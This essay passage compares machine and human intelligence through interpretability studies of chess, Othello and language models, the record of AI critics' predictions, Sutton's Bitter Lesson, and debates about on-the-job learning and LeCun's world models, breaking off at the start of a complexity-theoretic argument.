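Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, with its search switched off. Leela's network keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. In hard puzzles, the numbers for squares where later moves of the best line would land had an unusually large effect on the network's choice of current move. A probe could also predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

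Earlier researchers selected puzzles in which the chess network Leela finds a single best line, so they showed that it looks ahead but not how often. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that look-ahead varies a lot between positions, can extend seven moves and sometimes covers several lines. The network doesn't always act on what it finds. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles in which the right move ranks first partway through the network's computation but not at the end, and attributes this to general preferences the network learned in training. Human players also see a good sacrifice and then decide against it, though nobody knows whether the cause is similar.

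In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), Thomas McGrath and colleagues report that they could use probes to detect many human chess concepts, such as king safety, in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without any human games. However, AlphaZero's openings developed differently from those of human players. It began by trying all first moves about equally and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas people in the earliest recorded games mostly advanced the king's pawn and tried more alternatives over the centuries.

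In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for chess ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. They gave four of the world's top grandmasters positions that illustrated such ideas, showed them AlphaZero's moves and then tested them on new positions. All four did better than before. With so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement was just practice, but the result suggests that some of AlphaZero's strange moves rest on ideas that people can learn.

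### A board inside a text predictor

Chess networks receive the position as input. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues tested what a language model would learn from lists of moves alone. They trained a small model on games of Othello, in which players flip each other's discs on an eight-by-eight board, without giving the model the rules or showing it a board.

Li and colleagues' probes could nevertheless read the contents of the board from the model's internal numbers. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), the probes were wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. This baseline is needed because a powerful probe can work out part of the answer by itself. The researchers then changed the model's internal numbers to flip a disc on this internal board, and the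 model began to predict moves that were legal on the altered board.

Neel Nanda and colleagues found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that a model trained on Othello games records discs as "mine" or "yours" rather than black or white, so the labels swap at every turn. A person would probably find this confusing, but it suits a program that always has to predict the next player's move.

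Othello is a small game with exact rules. In a larger setting, a model can perform well even if its internal map is much less accurate. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues studied a model trained on taxi routes in Manhattan. It nearly always gave valid directions, but the map implied by those directions contained streets that don't exist. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, its success rate fell from nearly 100% to 67%.

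### Addition, rhymes and spiders

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 by adding 6 and 9 to get 15, writing the 5 and carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by Anthropic, finds the answer. It does roughly this:

1. One group of internal features estimates the size of the sum. From "about 36" and "about 60" it gets a range, say 88 to 97.
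2. At the same time, another group works only with the last digits. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.
3. Later layers combine the two results. The only number from 88 to 97 that ends in 5 is 95.

When someone asks the model how it got 95, its reply describes carrying the 1. The model learned to add by predicting answers and learned to explain addition from explanations that people wrote. Nothing in its training made its explanations match how it adds.

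People's reports of their own thinking can be wrong too. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, point to choice blindness. In one experiment, people chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and many explained why they had preferred the face they had not chosen. So a wrong explanation doesn't make the model unlike us. The model's method of adding is stranger, although plenty of adults would also avoid carrying when adding 59, by adding 60 and subtracting 1.

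Lindsey and colleagues also found that the model often settles on a rhyme before it starts the line that will end with it. This is evidence against the claim that a program writing one word at a time can't plan, although the plan covers only one line of verse. Anthropic's researchers gave another example in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026). After a line ending in "night", Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight." The researchers could detect "fight" inside the model at the start of that line. When they replaced it with "light", the model ended the line with "morning light". The word before the rhyme had also changed, so the model had chosen it to fit the new rhyme.

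The July paper is mainly about the "global workspace", an idea from neuroscience. According to this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work without our awareness, and a small selection of information, which we can talk about and reason with, becomes available to all of them. Wes Gurnee and colleagues looked for something in language models that does the same job. For each word in a model's vocabulary, they worked out which internal pattern makes the model more likely, on average, to write that word now or later. They could then see which patterns were active and swap one for another.

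Researchers had Sonnet 4.5 complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's internal pattern for "spider" was active, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Such swaps succeeded on 70% of 50 similar questions. In a longer sum, (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the patterns for 21, 42 and 49 became prominent one after another in a larger model. Someone doing the sum on paper would write down the same three numbers, though the model may calculate each one differently.

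In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish and the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French". The model named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for "hello". But when they asked it to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. People show a similar split between what they do automatically and what they can think about deliberately.

Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory for the brain, call the finding a landmark but list differences between the brain and the model. Loops between neurons keep information active in the brain's workspace, whereas a language model's computation passes through its layers only once for each piece of text. The model has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations, and it can access text from much earlier as readily as the last sentence. In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues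 question whether a language model has separate specialised processes for a workspace to connect.

### How much of a model these methods explain

These studies explain small parts of very large systems. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even for those prompts it captured only part of the computation. The unexplained parts may be less familiar than the ones researchers have described.

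The July method is biased in this direction because it can find only concepts that correspond to a single piece of text in the model's vocabulary. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the main results on a model from another company and finds them convincing. He still expects the method to miss things and produce false positives.

Interventions also fail quite often. Gurnee and colleagues tested whether one swap would carry over to different questions, such as a country's capital, language and continent, and it did in 76 of 192 trials. A successful swap is much better evidence of a model's method than a good answer alone, but it shows only that a pattern can produce an effect. The model might normally reach the same answer by another route as well.

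### How much they need to learn from

The clearest difference is how much data the machines need. By the age of 13, a child has heard or read perhaps 100 million words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion pieces of text, or roughly 11 trillion words. At the child's rate, taking in that many words would take more than a million years. Someone who played ten games of Go a day for 30 years would play about 110,000 games, while AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million in training.

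Comparing word counts alone is slightly unfair to the machines, because children also see, touch and try things, and they start with a brain shaped by evolution. LeCun estimated that the data reaching children's eyes exceeds the text any model had been trained on. Since 2023, researchers have held a contest called BabyLM for models trained on at most 100 million words. On grammar tests, the best early entries roughly matched Llama 2, which was trained on thousands of times more text, but they did worse on tests of understanding. They were also trained on the same text many times over. A machine can apparently learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child hears, but nobody has shown that it can learn everything else a child knows from so few.

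### Errors that people don't make

In 2023, Tom McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in which every letter had been moved 13 places along the alphabet. It succeeded 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. A person who knows the rule can decode either kind with a little patience. GPT-4 had been trained to write probable text, which interfered with a task where probability should hardly matter.

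The same year, Lukas Berglund and colleagues trained models on invented facts of the form "A is B". The models then could not answer questions that gave B and asked for A, unless the question also included the fact. People also recall some facts more easily in one direction, but rarely fail so completely.

The difference has shrunk in image recognition. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed people and networks pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. When the answer named one of the two, people chose the shape 96% of the time and a standard network chose it 22% of the time. A much larger network that Google described in 2023 chose the shape 87% of the time.

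The machines' skills are also uneven in ways that mislead people. We expect someone who can prove a famous conjecture to be able to design a sensible experiment, and someone who plays Go at a superhuman level to notice when their stones are being surrounded. Hofstadter's prediction about chess relied on this kind of expectation. Inferring one ability from another works fairly well for people, who tend to have both, but much less well for machines.

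### Comparing models with brains

Other researchers compare models with recordings of brain activity. They give people and a model the same sentences, find a weighted sum of the model's internal numbers that predicts the recordings, and test it on sentences they held back. In 2021 Martin Schrimpf and colleagues did this with 43 language models. For some recordings, the best model predicted nearly all the variation that could be predicted given the noise in the data. Models that were better at guessing the next word generally predicted the recordings better too.

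A year later, Ariel Goldstein and colleagues reported on nine epilepsy patients who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons and listened to a half-hour podcast. Their brain signals carried information about a word before the speaker said it. People therefore seem to predict words too, though prediction may not be all they do.

High scores in such comparisons can mislead, because a weighted sum of thousands of numbers can fit many things. In 2024 Ebrahim Feghhi and colleagues re-examined data that Schrimpf's team had used. Brain recordings made close together in time resemble one another, whatever the person is reading. When researchers picked the test sentences at random, a predictor that used only this closeness in time beat the language models.

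Reading times also suggest that language models don't predict words quite as people do. People slow down at words they don't expect, so a model that predicts words as people do should also predict where they slow down. Byung-Doh Oh and William Schuler found that larger models were worse at this, and that the match was best after about two billion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. With more training, models become better than people at predicting the next word, especially rare ones, so they become a worse guide to what surprises a human reader.

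### Similar in what, different in how

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982 that we can describe any information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, the steps it uses, and the physical parts that carry out those steps. For example, a pocket calculator and a person with a pencil both compute sums, but they use different steps and very different parts.

Machines and people are most alike in what they compute. A chess network and a master both assess the king's safety. To say how many legs a web-spinning animal has, a language model and a person both need to identify the animal as a spider first. The steps they take match in some tasks, such as finding the intermediate results of a long sum, but differ in others, such as adding 36 and 59. Computer chips and brains have little in common physically.

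Machines have differed from people most consistently in how they learn, which Marr's levels of analysis leave out. A chess network doesn't learn the game as a master does or have a master's brain, but it probably has something like a master's intuitive judgment of a position.

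## What the cases share and where they differ

When a machine does something without the human ability that critics thought it needed, the ability may have been unnecessary, or something else in the machine may have done the same job. The machine may also have passed a test without gaining the capability that people wanted the test to measure. The table calls these three outcomes "unnecessary", "replaced" and "test only".

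| Claim | Said to be needed | What worked | Years | Still undone | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess is open to computers "to only a small extent" (Dreyfus, 1965) | Awareness of the whole board | Fast search with hand-written scoring, 1997 | 32 | Nothing within the game | Unnecessary (disputed) |
| A Go program must "play smart like a person" (Fotland, 1997) | Human-like judgement | Learned networks with search, 2016 | 19 | Reliable play in odd positions | Replaced |
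| High-quality automatic translation is out of reach (Bar-Hillel, 1960) | Knowledge of the world | Networks trained on vast amounts of text, about 2024 | About 64 | Some ambiguous, signed and literary texts | Replaced |
| No machine can answer the sense of whatever people say (Descartes, 1637) | Reason | Language models, about 2022 | About 385 | Long tests with expert judges | Replaced (disputed) |
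| Harder mathematics is open to computers "to only a small extent" (Dreyfus, 1965) | Intuition | Language models with proof checkers, 2026 | 61 | Choosing good questions, explaining proofs | Replaced (disputed) |
| A machine without a body can't have skills such as driving (the Dreyfus brothers, 1986) | Bodily skill | Sensors and learned networks, 2020 | 34 | Driving everywhere, most housework | Driving: replaced (disputed). Manual work: no result yet |
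| Large amounts of text "would likely not help much" with the trophy sentences (Levesque and colleagues, 2012) | Background knowledge and reasoning | GPT-3, 2020 | 8 | Keeping track of space and physical events | Test only (disputed) |
| Models that write word by word are "doomed" in long answers (LeCun, 2023) | Planning, and a way to undo mistakes | Training on successful worked answers, 2024 | 1 | Open-ended research, high reliability on long tasks | Replaced |

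The number of years depends on which claim and result one chooses. For example, chess took 18 years if one counts from Hofstadter's 1979 remark.

Go is the clearest case of replacement, because AlphaGo's network played well without search. Deep Blue did without the general intelligence that Hofstadter expected it to need. Whether it also did without whatever lets a master notice a promising move is less clear, because its 8,000 hand-chosen patterns served some of the same purpose. Language models meet Descartes's standard for conversation, but GPT-4.5's success in the Turing test depended so much on its persona that "test only" describes that result better. Anyone who thinks the mathematical models merely recombine published ideas will say that they succeeded without insight. In driving, stored maps and remote helpers partly replace a driver's feel for the road. On the trophy sentences, the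 test's designers say that the programs never used common sense, though GPT-3 may have had a little.

Some of these disputes are about what words mean. AlphaGo has "intuition" if the word means picking out good moves without going through a list, but probably lacks it if the word means what a Go master experiences. The table defines such words by the job done, which is more favorable to the critics.

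### What the critics saw and what they missed

Most of the critics judged the methods of their day correctly. Nobody produced high-quality translation from a dictionary and a grammar, and no program beat a Go champion by brute force. Chess is the main exception, because the method Shannon described in 1950 worked once machines were fast enough.

Armstrong and colleagues, who assessed five famous AI predictions in 2014, call Dreyfus's 1965 predictions "astoundingly prescient". They credit him with seeing that the optimism of the time would fade, that ambiguity and context would cause trouble, and that people recognise objects largely by unconscious processes. They also think he was often right for the right reasons. Experts had good reason to doubt him because he had no background in AI. But they should have been less certain and watched whether the field kept stalling as he described.

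They fault Dreyfus for pushing his predictions to extremes and for not foreseeing that researchers would invent methods to overcome the problems he found. They quote his conclusion that in the long run people must think of "non-digital automata". Neural networks run on digital computers, so that conclusion makes it harder to defend him by saying they are the new kind of machine he was waiting for. They also set aside his later claim that he had never called anything impossible, because people tend to remember their predictions as better than they were.

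Dreyfus did recognise the promise of neural networks. Chauvet recounts that in 1988 Dreyfus and his brother defended the revived networks against researchers who favoured symbolic programs. The same year, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that such networks were worthwhile only as a way of implementing a symbolic system.

The critics usually mistook the human way of doing a job for the only way. Translation does take knowledge of the world, but nobody had to compile it into an encyclopedia. A network can learn the judgement needed to choose a Go move by playing millions of games against itself.

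Lacking a human ability more often made machines expensive, brittle or dependent on huge amounts of data than made them fail outright. Llama 3 was trained on about 100,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has encountered, and KataGo lost to opponents who surrounded its stones with rings that a novice can learn to stop. Handling objects is the exception, since robots still fail at most housework.

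Claims about understanding have fared best, because no performance could count against them. Searle granted the machine perfect answers from the start. Armstrong and colleagues nevertheless tried to extract predictions from the intuitions behind his argument:

1. Philosophical progress on how symbols get their meaning may help people to design AI.
2. Researchers who credit simple symbolic programs with understanding are mistaken, and their approach will fail.
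3. A team that builds a machine from brain-like parts is more likely to pass the Turing test than a team that programs an ordinary computer.

They judged the first two correct, citing the decline of symbolic AI, and thought it too early to judge the third. The decline supports the second prediction but is little evidence about the first. Nor does it support Searle's argument, which applies equally to a neural network running on a computer. The third prediction now looks wrong unless an artificial neural network counts as brain-like, since the models that passed the Turing test run on ordinary chips.

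They treat Lucas's argument from Gödel's theorem similarly, and take from it the prediction that self-reference will be a problem for advanced AI. Nothing in the recent mathematical results suggests that it has been a particular obstacle.

### Computing power and built-in knowledge

Many engineers agreed with the critics that a machine would need what people have, and tried to build it in. The computer scientist Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that this was the field's great recurring mistake. He described a pattern:

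1. Researchers build their own knowledge of a task into their programs.
2. This helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. Progress then levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hold it back.
4. A breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which uses more computing for search and learning.

Sutton's explanation is that computing gets exponentially cheaper, while researchers plan as if the amount available were fixed. Building in knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a program during a project of a few years, but vastly more computing becomes available over a somewhat longer period. In a speech recognition contest that DARPA sponsored in the 1970s, for instance, statistical programs beat programs that contained knowledge about words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. Sutton concluded that "building in how we think we think does not work in the long run".

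IBM's translation program and AlphaGo Zero fit this pattern well. Deep Blue fits it less well than Sutton suggests. He credits its 1997 chess victory to massive search, but its builders spent most of their last year on its hand-written evaluation function. AlphaZero is a better example because it learned its own evaluation function.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied a week later, in *A Better Lesson*, that human ingenuity was still involved but had moved elsewhere. Networks that label images, for example, work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose the training method and label the images with what they want the network to learn. Brooks described a network that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. He argued that a person wouldn't make this mistake because stop signs are red,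 but nobody had built into the network a way to recognise a colour under different lighting. He also objected that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20.

Brooks is right that people still contribute a great deal, but this is only partly an objection to Sutton's argument. Sutton mentions that modern vision networks keep a few built-in assumptions, including the one Brooks describes, that objects can appear anywhere in an image. That assumption is much more general than a list of 1,100 Go patterns, and Sutton's examples mostly involve specific knowledge like the Go patterns.

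But he included symmetries among the things people should stop building in, and there is evidence against that. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) describes a study by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh of networks that predict the forces between atoms. If a molecule turns, the forces on it turn with it. Networks with such symmetries built in kept their advantage over networks without them as the networks grew.

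Another objection is that more computing helps only when the future resembles the training data. *Epistemic Compression* (2026) argues that simple methods with built-in knowledge do better when conditions shift and data are noisy. KataGo's trouble with unfamiliar rings of stones is consistent with the objection, but nobody has shown that building in human Go knowledge would fix it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's argument but distinguishes knowing a field from specializing in it. People may need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system still benefits from working only on proteins.

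In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview, Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Sutton that language models were the lesson's great success. Sutton was doubtful. He said they use enormous amounts of computing but are also a way of putting in human knowledge, and he expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. One of his reasons is that the supply of human text is limited. Another resembles the arguments in the table. He said that animals learn by trying things and seeing what happens, and that "squirrels don't go to school", whereas language models imitate people. But the way animals learn doesn't show that machines must learn the same way.

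Patel asked why models could not start from human text and then learn from experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge has always turned out badly in practice, because people have trouble moving beyond it. AlphaGo supports him, since it began with human games and lost to a successor that didn't. Reasoning models are evidence against him so far, because they started from text and improved greatly through trial and error. He replied that mathematics is a special case, closer to planning than to learning about the physical world.

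### Which predictions people remember

The eight cases are a poor guide to how often critics are wrong, because wrong predictions are quoted more than correct ones. People quote Dreyfus on chess because he lost a game to a computer, but hardly anyone quotes a sceptic who correctly said in 2016 that there wouldn't be 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. ALPAC's remark that good machine translation was not "in immediate prospect" stayed true for decades, but it makes a less interesting story. Claims that machines will "never" do something are also at a disadvantage, because a single machine can refute them and no amount of waiting can confirm them.

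Some claims of impossibility are well founded. Armstrong and colleagues point out that the conservation of energy implies that every perpetual motion machine will fail. Unlike most of the critics' predictions, this one doesn't depend on how any particular machine works.

The optimists have a bad record too. Simon expected chess to take ten years, and it took forty. His forecast that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years has not come true after more than sixty. The proposal for the 1956 Dartmouth conference, which gave artificial intelligence its name, said that ten people could make significant progress in a summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and form concepts. Armstrong and colleagues think this would have seemed the most reliable forecast available, since the conference's organisers included leading experts and had divided the problem sensibly.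 Computers were already doing difficult mathematics, so the organisers had no reason to suspect that understanding English would be much harder. Like the critics, they used human minds as a guide to machines, in their case to judge which tasks were hard.

Systematic collections of forecasts are more informative than famous quotations. Armstrong and colleagues examined 95 forecasts, made between 1950 and 2012, of when human-level AI would arrive. Over a third put it 15 to 25 years after the forecast, and experts' dates were as scattered as everyone else's. The researchers also asked nine volunteers to judge 172 predictions that Ray Kurzweil had made in 1999 about 2009. The volunteers rated 42% true or weakly true. In his own reviews, Kurzweil gave himself 102 out of 108 and 127 out of 147.

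Chauvet proposed in 2018 that AI goes through a thirty-year cycle of early success, philosophical criticism and then difficulty or stagnation, with criticism peaking around 1958, 1988 and 2018. The two earlier rounds were little evidence for a cycle. The third round of criticism came, but language models then improved faster than ever.

### Tests that people dropped after machines passed them

Critics who call a test bad after a machine passes it can seem unwilling to accept any result, and sometimes that suspicion is fair. Dreyfus, for example, came to dismiss success at chess as uninteresting without admitting he had been wrong about it.

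But people often did learn something about the test. Deep Blue could do nothing but play chess, so it was reasonable to conclude that chess measures less than Hofstadter and Shannon had thought. The designers of the trophy sentences had good reason to conclude the same about their test, since models that passed it still lacked common sense in other ways. Davis had promised to take a statistical victory as a sign that statistics were enough for intelligence, but he didn't when it happened. He was probably right, but his example is a reason to put less weight on such promises.

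Critics who drop a test after a machine passes it have learned something if they also withdraw their claim that no machine could. Hofstadter did this after chess, and so did the designers of the trophy sentences. French can't be suspected of objecting to the Turing test only because a machine had passed it, since he published his objection in 1990, long before any machine came close.

Enthusiasts adjust tests as well, as the organisers of Eugene Goostman's contest did with their 30% pass mark.

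### Hofstadter's change of mind

Douglas Hofstadter's opinion of chess programs came partly from an argument about how they would have to work. According to passages from a book by Melanie Mitchell, reproduced in the online discussion *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, the psychologist and chess champion Eliot Hearst had persuaded him that programs would never reach the top without a general ability to perceive patterns and recognise abstract concepts. In 2014 Hofstadter told a group of Google researchers that he had been "dead wrong" about chess.

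By then Hofstadter's forecast about music was also in doubt, though he had said he would have staked his life on it. A program called EMI composed pieces in the style of Chopin. At a leading American music school, Hofstadter had a pianist play one of them and a little-known piece by Chopin, and many of the teachers thought EMI's was the real Chopin.

Hofstadter went much further in 2023, when Amy Jo Kim interviewed him in *Doug Hofstadter*. He had always thought human-level AI was possible in principle but hundreds of years away. Now he thought machines might surpass people in five years or in twenty, and said he had no way of knowing. He said machines had changed his mind by succeeding at chess, Go and translation, and then by giving sensible answers to hard questions and even writing poetry. He called it traumatic to have "some of your most core beliefs about the world start collapsing".

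Hofstadter also said that language models' words had begun to have meaning. He thought symbols have meaning when they track things in the world consistently over a long time, and that the models' symbols increasingly did so. The models still made absurd mistakes, such as a "proof" that every number of the form 3*n* + 1 is odd, although 3*n* + 1 is 4 when *n* is 1. Unlike Searle's view of understanding, Hofstadter's depends on what a machine does, so new machines could change his mind.

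Hofstadter was most surprised that signals in these networks travel in only one direction. He had written a book about the self as a "strange loop" and would never have expected deep thinking from a network without loops. Contributors to the online discussion replied that a model does have a loop of sorts, because each word it produces becomes part of the input for the next. If they are right, this feedback takes the place of loops inside the network. Otherwise, loops may be unnecessary for much of what Hofstadter thought required them.

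Hofstadter still doesn't admire everything the models write. According to The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the "nature of truth"* (2023), in July 2023 he examined GPT-4's attempt to explain, in his voice, why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. He called it "a travesty" and said it was an illusion that machines could validly replace human authors.

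## Judging a new argument from a missing mechanism

People now argue that machines lack something they would need to replace an employee or match human intelligence in general. Some of these arguments may be right, and four questions help to identify which.

1. Does the task need the mechanism, or do only people need it? Translation needs knowledge of the world whoever does it, but chess does not need general intelligence.
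2. Does the claim cover all machines or one design? Fotland was right that brute force would fail at Go, but that gave no indication of how soon another method would work.
3. Could something else do the mechanism's work? Bar-Hillel ruled out a universal encyclopedia, but a network trained on enough text turned out to do much of the same job.
4. What result, by what date, would count against the claim? Kapor's bet about the Turing test names both.

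An argument that does badly on these questions can still have a true conclusion, but it gives little reason to believe it.

### Learning on the job

A language model's weights normally stop changing when training ends. What a user tells the model becomes part of its input for that conversation, but the next conversation starts without it unless a program saves it.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton about language models, argued in June 2025 that the models can't replace most office workers because they don't learn on the job as people do. He thought people are useful mainly because they pick up context, examine their own failures and improve with practice. In October, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told him that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember, and that fixing this and other weaknesses would take about a decade. In December, Patel wrote that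 models might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as people do, though he expected partial progress sooner.

Most jobs require some learning. After six months, a good assistant knows which client hates phone calls and which supplier is always late. This knowledge has to carry over from one day to the next, but the job doesn't require it to be stored in a model's weights. Ma and Narayanan define learning from experience as changing one's "internal or external states" in pursuit of a goal, so a program that keeps useful notes in a file would count as learning.

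Patel answered this with an analogy to teaching the saxophone by letting a student try once, sending them away when they make a mistake, and giving written notes to the next student, who has never played. Nobody would learn that way, however good the notes were. The Dreyfus brothers raised much the same objection to written rules for driving. The objection is a good one for skills that people can't put into words, but much office work already consists of documents, and notes may be enough for that.

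Notes also take up space in a model's input. Some models can take in about a million tokens at once, or roughly 750,000 words. An employee who reads, hears and writes 30,000 words a day would fill that in 25 working days. After that, a program has to discard some of the text, possibly including something that matters later.

The alternative is to keep changing the weights. This is hard because training a network on new material can make it worse at what it could already do, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But in September 2025 the company behind Cursor, a program for writing code, said it was repeatedly retraining the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using data on which suggestions people had accepted. It could release a new version and collect the data for the next one in about two hours. That model learns what programmers in general like, however, not how one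 office works.

Evidence on how well current substitutes work is mixed. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office for about a month. An employee questioned the staff discount, since nearly all the customers were staff. The model agreed and announced that it would end the discounts, but was offering them again within days. A second trial later that year, with newer models, better tools and stricter procedures, went better. The research agents described earlier showed a similar weakness in 2026, answering repeated criticism mainly by adding caveats.

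Google reported in 2024 that its model Gemini 1.5 Pro could translate into Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers, after receiving a grammar book, a word list and some example sentences as input. With no change to its weights, it did this nearly as well as a person who had studied the same material, though it was worse at translating from Kalamang into English. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which come without instructions, also show a model with fixed weights learning during a task, especially when OpenAI's own software managed its memory.

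None of this shows that a model can get better at one job for months, as a new employee does. Patel and Karpathy identified a real weakness, but it is specific to one way of running models, and notes or retraining may make up for it. Their forecasts are about how long a solution will take, so they are compatible with models eventually replacing many workers.

Patel deserves credit for naming a result and a date. In his June essay he gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person. A narrower test could come sooner:

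1. Give a model and several new employees the same job for six months, with the same documents and feedback.
2. In the last month, give the same new assignments to all of them and to a fresh copy of the model that has none of the notes or retraining.
3. Measure how much better the experienced model does than the fresh copy, and how much better the employees do than they did in their first month.

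The fresh copy is needed because a model may do well at a job without having learned anything from it. The claim will look strong if no model available by the end of 2028 improves even half as much as the employees do, but it is wrong if one improves as much as they do in several different jobs.

### LeCun's missing world model

Some versions of Yann LeCun's general claim about language models are much bolder than others. In May 2025, according to Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that nobody would reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". That does not rule out language models with other kinds of training. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports a stronger version from September 2026, that this type of technology is "not a viable path" (in French, "pas un chemin viable") to systems with intelligence like ours. He gave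 his reason in October, according to Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026), saying that language models do not reliably understand physical laws or predict the consequences of actions.

LeCun thinks language models lack a world model, which predicts the state of the world after an action and so lets a machine plan. He left Meta and co-founded AMI Labs to build such models. Brown University (2026) puts the company's funding at over a billion dollars. He therefore has a stake in the argument, though the companies he criticises have a larger one.

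His proposed design is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, or JEPA. A network that predicts every dot of the next video frame has to guess how each leaf on a tree will move. A JEPA network instead summarises each scene as a list of numbers and predicts the next summary, which can leave the leaves out. (Training has to stop the network from giving every scene the same summary, which would make prediction easy and useless.) To move an object, a robot can use it like this:

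1. It summarises what its camera sees now and a picture of the goal.
2. It considers many possible movements and predicts the summary that would follow each one.
3. It makes the movement whose predicted summary is closest to the goal's.
4. It looks again and repeats.

In 2025 Meta trained a network of this kind on over a million hours of video and then only 62 hours of robot data. Robot arms using it picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in new laboratories 65% to 80% of the time. This is good evidence that world models are useful. But moving a cup is far from human-level intelligence, and the result does not show that language models can't do the same.

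LeCun is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way to predict what its actions will do, but it is less clear that language models lack one. The Othello experiments found a usable model of a board inside a network trained only on lists of moves, while the taxi experiment found an unreliable map of Manhattan. Engineers also build robot controllers from language models trained on pictures and demonstrations.

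In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026), LeCun grants that language models can pass the bar exam and write code but calls them "completely useless, essentially" on real signals such as video from industrial sensors. This goes too far, because in 2024 researchers at Waymo trained a version of Gemini to take images from a car's cameras and write out the car's planned path as text. The model did well on recorded test drives, though it was a research project and did not replace the software in Waymo's cars.

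He also says this gap is why there are still no domestic robots and no cars that can drive themselves everywhere. Robots' trouble with housework supports this claim to some extent. But no other design, including his own, has produced these machines either, so their absence isn't evidence against language models in particular.

His comparison between a child's eyes and a model's training text has become weaker too. In the version described earlier, the child received about 50 times as much data. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives a version with 2 million bytes a second from the eyes instead of 20 million, and a model trained on 20 trillion pieces of text at three bytes each:

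- child: 16,000 × 3,600 × 2 million ≈ 115 trillion bytes
- model: 20 trillion × 3 = 60 trillion bytes

The child's lead has fallen to less than double. These figures make it hard to argue that text is simply too small a source.

Whether LeCun is right depends largely on what "language model" and "human-level" mean. If a language model is a program that has learned only from text, he may well be right, but few leading systems now fit that description. If it means any system built around a network that predicts the next piece of its data, including pictures and movements, his claim is much bolder. A missing model of the physical world matters more if human-level intelligence includes cooking dinner than if it includes only work at a computer.

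A test should therefore settle these meanings beforehand. Researchers could give identical robots two kinds of controller, one based on a language model and the other on JEPA, and train both on the same video and demonstrations. An outside group would choose 50 household tasks in homes that neither controller had seen. LeCun's claim would gain support if, by the end of 2029, the JEPA controller did most of the tasks as well as a person and the language-model controller remained far behind. The claim would be wrong about physical work if the language-model controller matched a person. If both failed, the test would not favour either design.

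Alliancy reports that LeCun expects machines to surpass human intelligence eventually, though not within three years.

### A proof that learning is intractable

LeCun's argument is about what one design lacks. It would be a much stronger claim that no method of learning could work, and van Rooij, Guest and colleagues claim to have proved something close to that in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024). They say that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable", which means roughly that the computing required grows too fast for any realistic machine. They call existing AI systems "at best decoys".

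Guerzhoy (2024) sets out the argument and objects to it in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. In the proof, a hypothetical engineer, Dr. Ingenia, can collect examples that pair a situation with what a person did in it. She must find a program, below a fixed length, that picks an acceptable behaviour more often than guessing would. If five of 100 possible behaviours are acceptable, guessing succeeds 5% of the time. She only has to beat that by a margin that doesn't shrink too quickly as the situations become more complex. This is a very low standard, so a proof that she can't meet it would be striking.

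The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Computer scientists already regard a certain problem as intractable. Someone receives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short, fast program can predict every label, or no short program can do noticeably better than guessing. The task is to say which.
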